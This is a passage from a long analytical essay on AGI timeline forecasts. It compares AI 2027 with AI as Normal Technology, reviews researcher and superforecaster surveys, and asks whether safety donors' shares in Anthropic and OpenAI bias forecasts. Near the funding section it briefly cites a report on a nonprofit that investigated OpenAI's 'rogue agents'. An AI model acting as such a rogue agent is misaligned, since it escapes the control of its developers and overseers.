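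Epoch AI published contrary evidence on 17 November 2026. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. An AI as good as top experts at virtually everything would have passed easily, so the AGI the authors are forecasting had not arrived.

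The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. Mathematics is a good subject for training because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it. Nobody can check in the same way whether a research report leads with the right finding. If progress on work that is hard to check stays slow, Tadepalli's objection is correct and AGI could come years after AI has automated much of AI research.

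### The forecast that AI would be normal

The best-known sceptical forecast, *AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the same month as AI 2027. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing better methods from building useful products and getting people and institutions to adopt them. They think adoption is the slow part because organisations have to rearrange their work, and hospitals or courts can't tolerate many errors. So they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

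The essay is hard to grade by the rule that Lifland and Kokotajlo applied to their own forecasts, because it has no timetable and so no predicted pace to compare with actual progress. It does contain a few testable predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Giving to charity isn't clearly against one's interests, so the result seems to weaken the prediction without clearly refuting it.

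Revenue is also some evidence against slow adoption, since it grew faster in 2025 than even AI 2027 had predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company can pay for AI long before changing how it works. Epoch's November results support them, since models that excel on tests fell short in an actual job. Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about decades, so nothing that happened by the end of 2026 could have disproved it.

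AI 2027 therefore has the better record on what AI can do, and it took the greater risk of being wrong. But it has not yet shown that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about how fast the rest of society changes. If AI takes over research inside a few companies in 2028 while most hospitals, schools and courts in 2032 still work much as they do now, AI 2027 will have been right about AI's capabilities and Narayanan and Kapoor about how slowly society adopts them.

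## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* each express the views of a few people. If safety funding explains short timelines, AI researchers who don't depend on it should expect AGI much later, and surveys can show whether they do. The longest-running series is from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has questioned researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences.

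### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to 18,459 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Most answered a question about when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to disregard whether anyone would adopt it and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Their average forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier.

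A smaller group of 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should nearly coincide. This group's forecast was 2116. The same gap appears in the first survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

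| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The order of the questions may be part of the reason. The occupations group first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

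Smaller changes in wording matter too. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was by a given year. Respondents given the first format put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. Neither estimate is very reliable as a date. The drop between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable, because both surveys used the same wording and even the 34-year estimate is below the 2022 average of 37 years across all respondents.

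Researchers must also choose how to combine the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves, so a minority of firm sceptics can push the published date back a long way. Suppose six people out of ten give AGI an even chance by 2035 and the other four say "never". The average reaches 50% only at the date by which the six give AGI an 83% chance, which could be decades after 2035.

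The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that calls advanced AI "sooner than we thought". At least one of its forecasts was far too late. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the same month the results came out. Todd adds that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2023 respondents had expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

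### The sponsor's interest

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Its acknowledgements thank Jaan Tallinn, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, among many others, so its organizers were close to the people whose views it might support.

Critics told Scientific American that this closeness affected the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey and declined to take part. He said many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and some asked him to assume that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it, because it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads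 AI Impacts, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI doom.

Dietterich's objection applies to the questions about consequences but not to those about dates. Respondents who thought machines would never match people at everything could answer "never" when asked for a date, and AI Impacts recorded that answer as 100 million years.

These surveys would have disappointed donors who wanted early dates. The abstract of the 2023 paper gives 2116 alongside 2047, and critics of short timelines can quote either one. In 2022, the surveyed conference authors gave 2060, while Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2040. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, was therefore helping to pay for surveys that gave later dates than its own analyst did.

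Surveys by other teams provide a further check. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, of Auburn University's business school, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. The dates from AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys fall between those two. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* and also got 2060, but two of the team had worked on the 2016 survey, so their result is less independent.

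The Auburn result also shows how much a forecast depends on the last few tasks, since raising the threshold from 90% of tasks to 99% doubled the predicted wait. Anyone who compares a forecast about "most jobs" with one about "every task" could mistake a difference in thresholds for a disagreement about AI.

### The 85% who didn't answer

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also objects that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors might well give later dates.

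An older survey shows that samples can overrepresent people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2012–13 poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. Toby Walsh, who wanted a broader sample, notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that the AGI group had been the most enthusiastic about replying.

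AI Impacts tried to avoid a sample full of enthusiasts. Its invitations described the subject only vaguely, and it offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Most groups it could compare replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts probably did not dominate the sample.

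If a tenth of the researchers invited were preoccupied with AGI and replied at twice the rate of everyone else, they would make up 18% of the respondents. That would move the average forecast earlier, but probably not by decades. The wording of the questions affects the average forecast far more.

### The extinction figures

News coverage of the 2023 survey mostly ignored the dates and reported a 5% chance of extinction. The median answer was 5% for most of the questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% for one version. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. AI Impacts stresses in its methods *FAQ* that four different wordings got similar answers. Critics distrust these answers most, but they are fairly stable across wordings. The dates attract less criticism, although a change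 in wording can move them by decades.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's account, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation), concludes that existential risk is not the main worry for most of them. This can fit with surveys that ask how likely extinction is, because a person may put extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

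Over half of the 2024 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. These answers show that the worry extends well beyond people on safety grants, but they aren't forecasts of when AGI will come.

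### AAAI members, officials and company staff

In 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research ran the survey that sceptics of AGI cite most often. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

AAAI is a scientific society, so a safety donor's preferences can't explain that result. But the question was about method rather than timing, so the result can't be compared directly with the 2047 forecast. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more big idea could expect that idea next year or next century. The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers didn't expect scaling alone to produce AGI, although it's unclear what "current approaches" covered in 2025, when companies were already adding new kinds of training to the language models they had been scaling up.

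National security officials gave much earlier dates. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed military planners, policymakers and technical experts. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of them expect AGI-like systems within a few years. They don't generally depend on safety grants, but the Future of Life Institute, a safety funder, supported the project and was a partner in it, according to the think tank's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The survey could also easily over-represent people who take AI risk seriously, because all 111 respondents had agreed to discuss it.

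*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a comparison from Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

That very large difference is between Anthropic staff and the public, not between groups of AI researchers. Much of Anthropic's work is programming, which AI does unusually well, and nurses and electricians have good reason to answer differently about their own jobs. Programmers at an ordinary software company would be a better comparison group. Staff may also have seen more of what AI can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said it had cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public.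 Staff also own shares in the company, and the survey can't separate the effect of that financial interest from that of their experience.

### Superforecasters, wrong in the slow direction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy has funded generously, also questions superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI to protect. In the institute's 2022 tournament, 88 of them debated threats to humanity with specialists. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 0.38%, the median AI expert at 3%, and the median expert on existential risk in general at 4.75%.

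This result suited people who think safety money inflates alarm, since the forecasters with the best records put the risk of extinction at an eighth of the AI experts' figure. But the superforecasters did badly at predicting AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and in 2025 AI did it. One such miss could be bad luck, and it doesn't refute their extinction estimate, which can't be checked yet. Still, that estimate may have been low partly because they expected slower progress.

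The institute now runs a standing panel, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. When the panel's forecasts have been wrong, they have also mostly underestimated the speed of progress. Todd, a panel member, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 94% by September. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when experts were asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, one quarter gave only 30% and another quarter gave 81%, though even 81% now looks cautious.

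In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel directly about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

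Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than the experts' overall forecast. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Together, these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which implies a 60% chance overall. Interpolating between these two points puts the overall forecast at 50% around 2057.

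The wording could also make forecasts later. The institute asked when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 might give a later date to allow time for colleagues to accept it. An earlier question that also asked experts to predict the panel's judgement had been misreported. The panel's first report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, a figure that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) and others repeated. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best match in 2030. An expert certain that progress would be slow would still have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to pick the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

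Between 2025 and 2026, panellists came to expect larger effects from AI. In both years, the institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change of membership can't explain the rise, because both averages cover the same people in each year. The increase was larger among the superforecasters, who have less professional stake in AI.

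### How far safety leaders differ, and why

In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. It defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

| Group | When asked | What has to happen | Expected date |
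|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Statements up to 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Authors at AI conferences | October 2023 | AI can do every task | 2047 |

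The gap between the safety leaders and the panel's experts is 17 years, or about 24 if the experts' date allows for the chance that AGI doesn't come this century. The two groups' definitions of AGI affect this gap in opposite directions. The safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs, and one of them said that leaving those out would bring the date forward by one to three years. The panel's definition requires better performance in every office occupation. Overall, people who lead AI safety organisations expect AGI roughly 15 to 25 years sooner than AI experts at large.

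The gap isn't new, but not everyone involved in safety funding gave earlier dates than the researchers surveyed. In 2022, the median forecast among AI conference authors was 2060, while Cotra's was 2040. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had given a median of 2060 in 2021, the same as the conference authors' a year later.

Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. If one AI researcher in ten expects AGI by 2033, those researchers need to be nine times as likely as the rest to become safety leaders for half the leaders to share their view. If one in five expects it, they need to be four times as likely. Both ratios are plausible, because a researcher who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to leave a good job and start a safety organisation. titotal made a similar point when the results came out, adding that people who worry about AI but don't think AGI is close tend to call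 themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a summit. Another commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas. The organisers accepted that the group was "heavily selected" but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk.

The same sorting happens without safety grants. In the 2018 Auburn survey, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general conferences. The earliest dates in the table come from company leaders, whose belief that AGI is near doesn't depend on foundation money.

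The incentive effect remains possible but unproven, since people who adopted short timelines to please donors would give the same survey answers as people who sincerely believed in them. To distinguish the two groups, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is feasible. They recontacted respondents from the 2016 survey and found that their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although there were too few respondents to rule out chance. A new survey could recontact the people who answered in 2023, record which of them had since received safety funding, and check whether their forecasts had moved earlier by more than those of colleagues who received none.

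## Donors and advocates who own stakes in AI companies

The heads of AI companies, who predict AGI sooner than almost anyone, own shares that gain value if investors believe them. Some donors to AI safety work have owned such shares too. Taken literally, the accusation that these donors profit means that they make money when the public thinks AGI is close.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

One early financial tie between a safety funder and an AI company was a $30 million grant, paid over three years, that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenAI in March 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the grant involved no shares. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on OpenAI's board and joint oversight of its safety and governance work.

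Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why its $30 million grant to OpenAI was so much larger than its other AI grants. It reasoned that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that only tried to reduce the risk. The possibility of early AGI therefore helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund a company trying to build it. But Open Philanthropy was planning for a possibility, and a year earlier Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

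The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It didn't mention that Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Politico reported that investment in a 2023 investigation.

Critics at the time mostly asked what Open Philanthropy was buying with the money. The funder had said that most of the benefit would come from the partnership. If that was accurate, it had paid $30 million mainly for influence. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that anyone who thought Open Philanthropy simply wanted to spend $30 million on AI, and that no other organisation could absorb it, would have to disbelieve the funder's own account.

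Five months after publishing the grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing such relationships and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says some of the disclosures had unnecessarily infringed on the privacy of staff and grantees. That's a reasonable concern, but the change made it harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest just as AI companies were becoming valuable.

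Karnofsky's tie through his wife, Daniela Amodei, became worth far more than the grant. She co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is its president. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder holds about 240 million shares, which would be worth $19.9 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing. This is about as clear a case as critics could find of a safety funder with a family interest in AI share prices. But in 2021 Karnofsky's median date for transformative AI was 2060. Although the shares were worth much less then, somebody trying to promote an AI company wouldn't choose a date so far away.

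### Moskovitz's and Tallinn's shares in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn says he thought it was great to have a company focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. He didn't take a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board, and Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in Anthropic.

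Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, to address the safety and security of transformative AI. He pledged that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work." Mike Levine, then Open Philanthropy's spokesman, called it "misguided" to think that the organisation, its funders or its grantees were after money.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna later went further than the pledge. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. The Times said the stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Levine declined to name the nonprofit.

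Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). The next day they fell almost to $83 before closing at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120. How many shares Tallinn still holds is unclear.

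The transfer is good evidence against the simplest version of the profit claim, at least for Moskovitz and Tuna. They gave up billions well before the listing, and a higher share price no longer makes them richer. It may still increase the money available for causes they care about, which a donor can want as much as an investor wants a return. If Levine named the nonprofit, outsiders could check whether it pays anyone who publishes forecasts of AGI. Tallinn gives a great deal through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but annual giving is different from having already given up the shares.

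Tallinn was a prominent safety donor before Anthropic existed, and he co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk. But according to Fortune (2020), his experience as an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google's parent company, first made him worry about AI. His fear of AI therefore came before he held shares in Anthropic, but after he first invested in an AI company.

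### Future grants and share prices

Most of the money for AI safety has so far come from a fortune made at Facebook, so talk of imminent AGI has done little to increase that fortune, though this may change.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff will have about $370 billion for philanthropy. The foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI accounts for about $220 billion of that, and Anthropic's founders and staff account for the remaining roughly $150 billion. If the owners gave away 10% a year, grants would come to about $37 billion.

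Nearly all of this wealth is shares in two companies. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, although Kanchwala notes in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* that the pledges aren't binding. At $83 a share, 80% of the founders' holdings is worth about $112 billion, and each $1 change in the share price changes that value by $1.3 billion.

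The effect of a fall in share prices depends on how much the owners give away each year:

| Share prices | Assets | Grants at 10% a year | At 5% | At 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Ransohoff assumed | $370 billion | $37 billion | $18.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Anthropic's halves | $295 billion | $29.5 billion | $14.8 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Both companies' halve | $185 billion | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion | $2.8 billion |

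The lower payout rates are realistic. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, and that private foundations need to pay out only 5%. Cutting the payout rate from 10% to 1.5% would reduce grants far more than halving both share prices would.

AI safety will get only part of the money. A tenth of the $37 billion would be $3.7 billion a year, twice what Manifund expects for the whole field in 2026. If both share prices halved, funding would fall back to about the 2026 level, and organisations that had expanded in the meantime would have to cut staff. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for checking AI companies could shrink just when the case for checking them grew stronger.

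This gives grantees an interest in AI share prices even if they own no shares. Reich describes a second link, through the share of their wealth that donors give each year. Donors who expect AGI within ten years have reason to give quickly, because charity may be needed less in a world of abundance and there may be little time to prevent a catastrophe. If that belief moved donors from giving 5% a year to 10%, grants would double without any change in share prices. Grantees would therefore gain if donors came to expect AGI sooner, but these donors already work at or own AI companies and probably don't need grantees to inform them about it.

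Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and added that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Asterisk that he expected well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations like his, partly because the OpenAI Foundation holds about half of it and makes its own decisions.

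Berger is right about where Coefficient's money has come from. But Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and reports that people expect it to be one of the two main channels for the new giving. Coefficient gives expected donations as a reason to expand now. An organisation that expects such donations might hesitate to criticise Anthropic. Anthropic's donors could reduce the problem by committing many years of funding in advance, or by selling shares before they give.

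### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The best-known accusation against an advocate rather than a donor concerned Dan Hendrycks and a much smaller company. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and, in the final version, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

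Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells tools to protect them. When the company launched publicly in July 2024, the news site Pirate Wires alleged that he stood to profit from the law he was promoting.

The conflict of interest was real, because a law that makes developers prove their models are safe creates demand for model testing, and Gray Swan could have bid for that work. But the bill didn't reserve any of it for Gray Swan, few developers would have met the $100 million threshold, and a company that helps secure a model is badly placed to audit it independently. If ten developers had each spent $2 million a year on outside testing and Gray Swan had won a quarter of that work, it would have received $5 million a year, which is a lot for a new company but not obviously enough to explain years of campaigning.

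Hendrycks gave up his shares the same month. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs too. He kept supporting the bill afterwards, so the shares can't have been his only reason for backing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The dispute over Hendrycks and Gray Swan had little to do with when AGI will arrive. SB 1047 applied to models according to what they cost to train, and in 2024 Gray Swan could already sell its tools to companies worried about hackers. Hendrycks's critics had therefore found a possible motive for him to support regulation, but not to predict early AGI.

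### What a donor's campaign does to the share price

Gray Swan's owners could have gained from both alarm and regulation. A shareholder in Anthropic may gain from alarm but lose from regulation, because news that AGI is near suggests large future profits, while a slowdown would delay or prevent them.

Invented numbers can show how the two effects compare. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion if it can keep training new models and $500 billion under a moratorium. A campaign that raises the chance of a moratorium from 5% to 10% should lower the share price by about 3.4%. A donor with a $3 billion stake would lose about $100 million. For the donor to break even, the campaign's warnings about AGI would have to raise the price by about 3.6%, and investors have already heard much the same predictions from the companies.

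The result changes if the regulation is mild enough to hurt only smaller rivals, because the donor would then gain twice. Even a moratorium might help the leading companies in some ways, since they could keep selling their current models without paying to train new ones. But investors who value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars are presumably counting on much better models.

Moskovitz and Tallinn both support restrictions that would probably hurt their investments. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." In early December, Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people lost control of AI, and that using AI to build better AI "needs to stop." *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tallinn would let people keep using current models.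 He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

That last remark is the hardest to explain as self-interest. A general warning about powerful AI might attract investors, but a government order blocking one of its products would reduce Anthropic's sales and do nothing to its competitors. Tallinn may be rich enough not to mind, but then money isn't a strong motive for his predictions either.

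Other advocates have turned against Anthropic, the company whose shares were supposed to benefit. More than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed." Such opposition counts against the claim that donors pay the movement to promote their investment.

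Share prices could provide a more direct test. A researcher could compare how AI shares move after a prominent forecast of early AGI that proposes no new rules, and after news of new restrictions without a forecast. If forecasts raise prices and restrictions lower them, donors who fund both are working partly against their own investments. If both raise prices, the profit claim becomes much stronger. Events like Coxon's resignation would be of little use, because he predicted disaster and prompted calls for regulation in the same week. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, so a study of earlier events would need to use companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet.

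The donors' own trades would also be useful evidence. An investor who wanted to profit from alarm would sell after a warning had pushed the price up, while one who cared about the money and expected a campaign for a moratorium to succeed would sell before the campaign began. A donor who publishes a schedule of sales in advance, or hands the shares to an independent trustee, can't easily time sales in either way.

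## Industry money and the commercial value of claims about AGI

Donors' shares are a small part of the money that depends on what people believe about AI, and defenders of AI safety often answer the accusation by pointing to the rest. In October 2026 Fortune reported that four companies planned capital spending of about $740 billion for the year: Amazon about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is 400 times what Manifund expects the whole AI safety field to receive in 2026.

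That ratio shows how much the companies have at stake, but not how much they spend on persuasion. Capital spending pays for chips, buildings and power supplies, along with some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. A company with that much equipment to pay for wants investors to expect strong demand for AI, but ordinary demand from programmers and advertisers would be enough.

A company also wants different audiences to believe different things about AGI. It benefits if investors think AGI is near when it is raising capital, but when it faces regulation, it benefits if lawmakers think AI is harmless or its dangers remote. An executive can satisfy both audiences by saying that AGI will come soon and be safe, which is close to what Andreessen wrote in 2023.

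### What an early date is worth

A hypothetical example shows how large the first incentive could be. Suppose investors think an AI company is worth $3 trillion if it reaches AGI within five years and $200 billion if it doesn't. If they put the chance at 20%, the company is worth $760 billion. Persuading them that the chance is 25% adds $140 billion, almost fifty times the total on Weiss-Blatt's map of AI safety money. Investors presumably know that founders have this incentive and discount their claims, but even a heavily discounted claim could be worth billions.

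The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applies this reasoning to warnings. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic calls the essay "a pitch deck too". Calling a technology the most consequential in history is a warning, but it is also what investors hope to hear, and a company that presents itself as the responsible one stands out from its rivals.

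The 17-day gap between the essay and the funding round proves little. No company raises $30 billion in 17 days, so the talks must have started before the essay came out, though Anthropic could still have timed the essay to help. Anthropic also issues warnings often. If it published one every 30 days, a funding round that closed on a random day would have a 57% chance of closing within 17 days after a warning.

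The New Republic also quotes a prediction by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, which is more relevant because it has a date. Clark thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build a better version of itself without help. The same day, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic wanted to raise tens of billions more, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Clark had a large financial interest in being believed, but his date was later than the AI Futures Project's November forecast for much the same milestone.

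The New Republic also objected that Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and research on how models work, were too modest for someone who thought AI might destabilise civilisation within a year or two. This was a fair point in the spring, but by September Amodei was calling for companies to slow down together, which is closer to what one would expect from someone who believed the warning.

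### Warnings as a distraction

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a seller's claims and changes only the tone. For example, a critic who warns that a chatbot will soon outwit humanity accepts that the chatbot is extremely capable. Critics can do this without being paid, so if Vinsel is right, exaggerated claims could spread through the safety movement even without donors. But the label fits only when the seller's claims are false, so applying it to a forecast of AGI doesn't show that the predicted date is too early.

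Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives use warnings about future harms to draw attention away from present ones, and that this tactic is new. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

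His main evidence is the timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

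Lawmakers may have turned their attention to extinction risk because of the warnings, or because ChatGPT had just appeared and changed what many people thought AI might do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hadn't signed the March letter. The final AI Act also put extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so if the warnings were a strategy for avoiding regulation, it had little success. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

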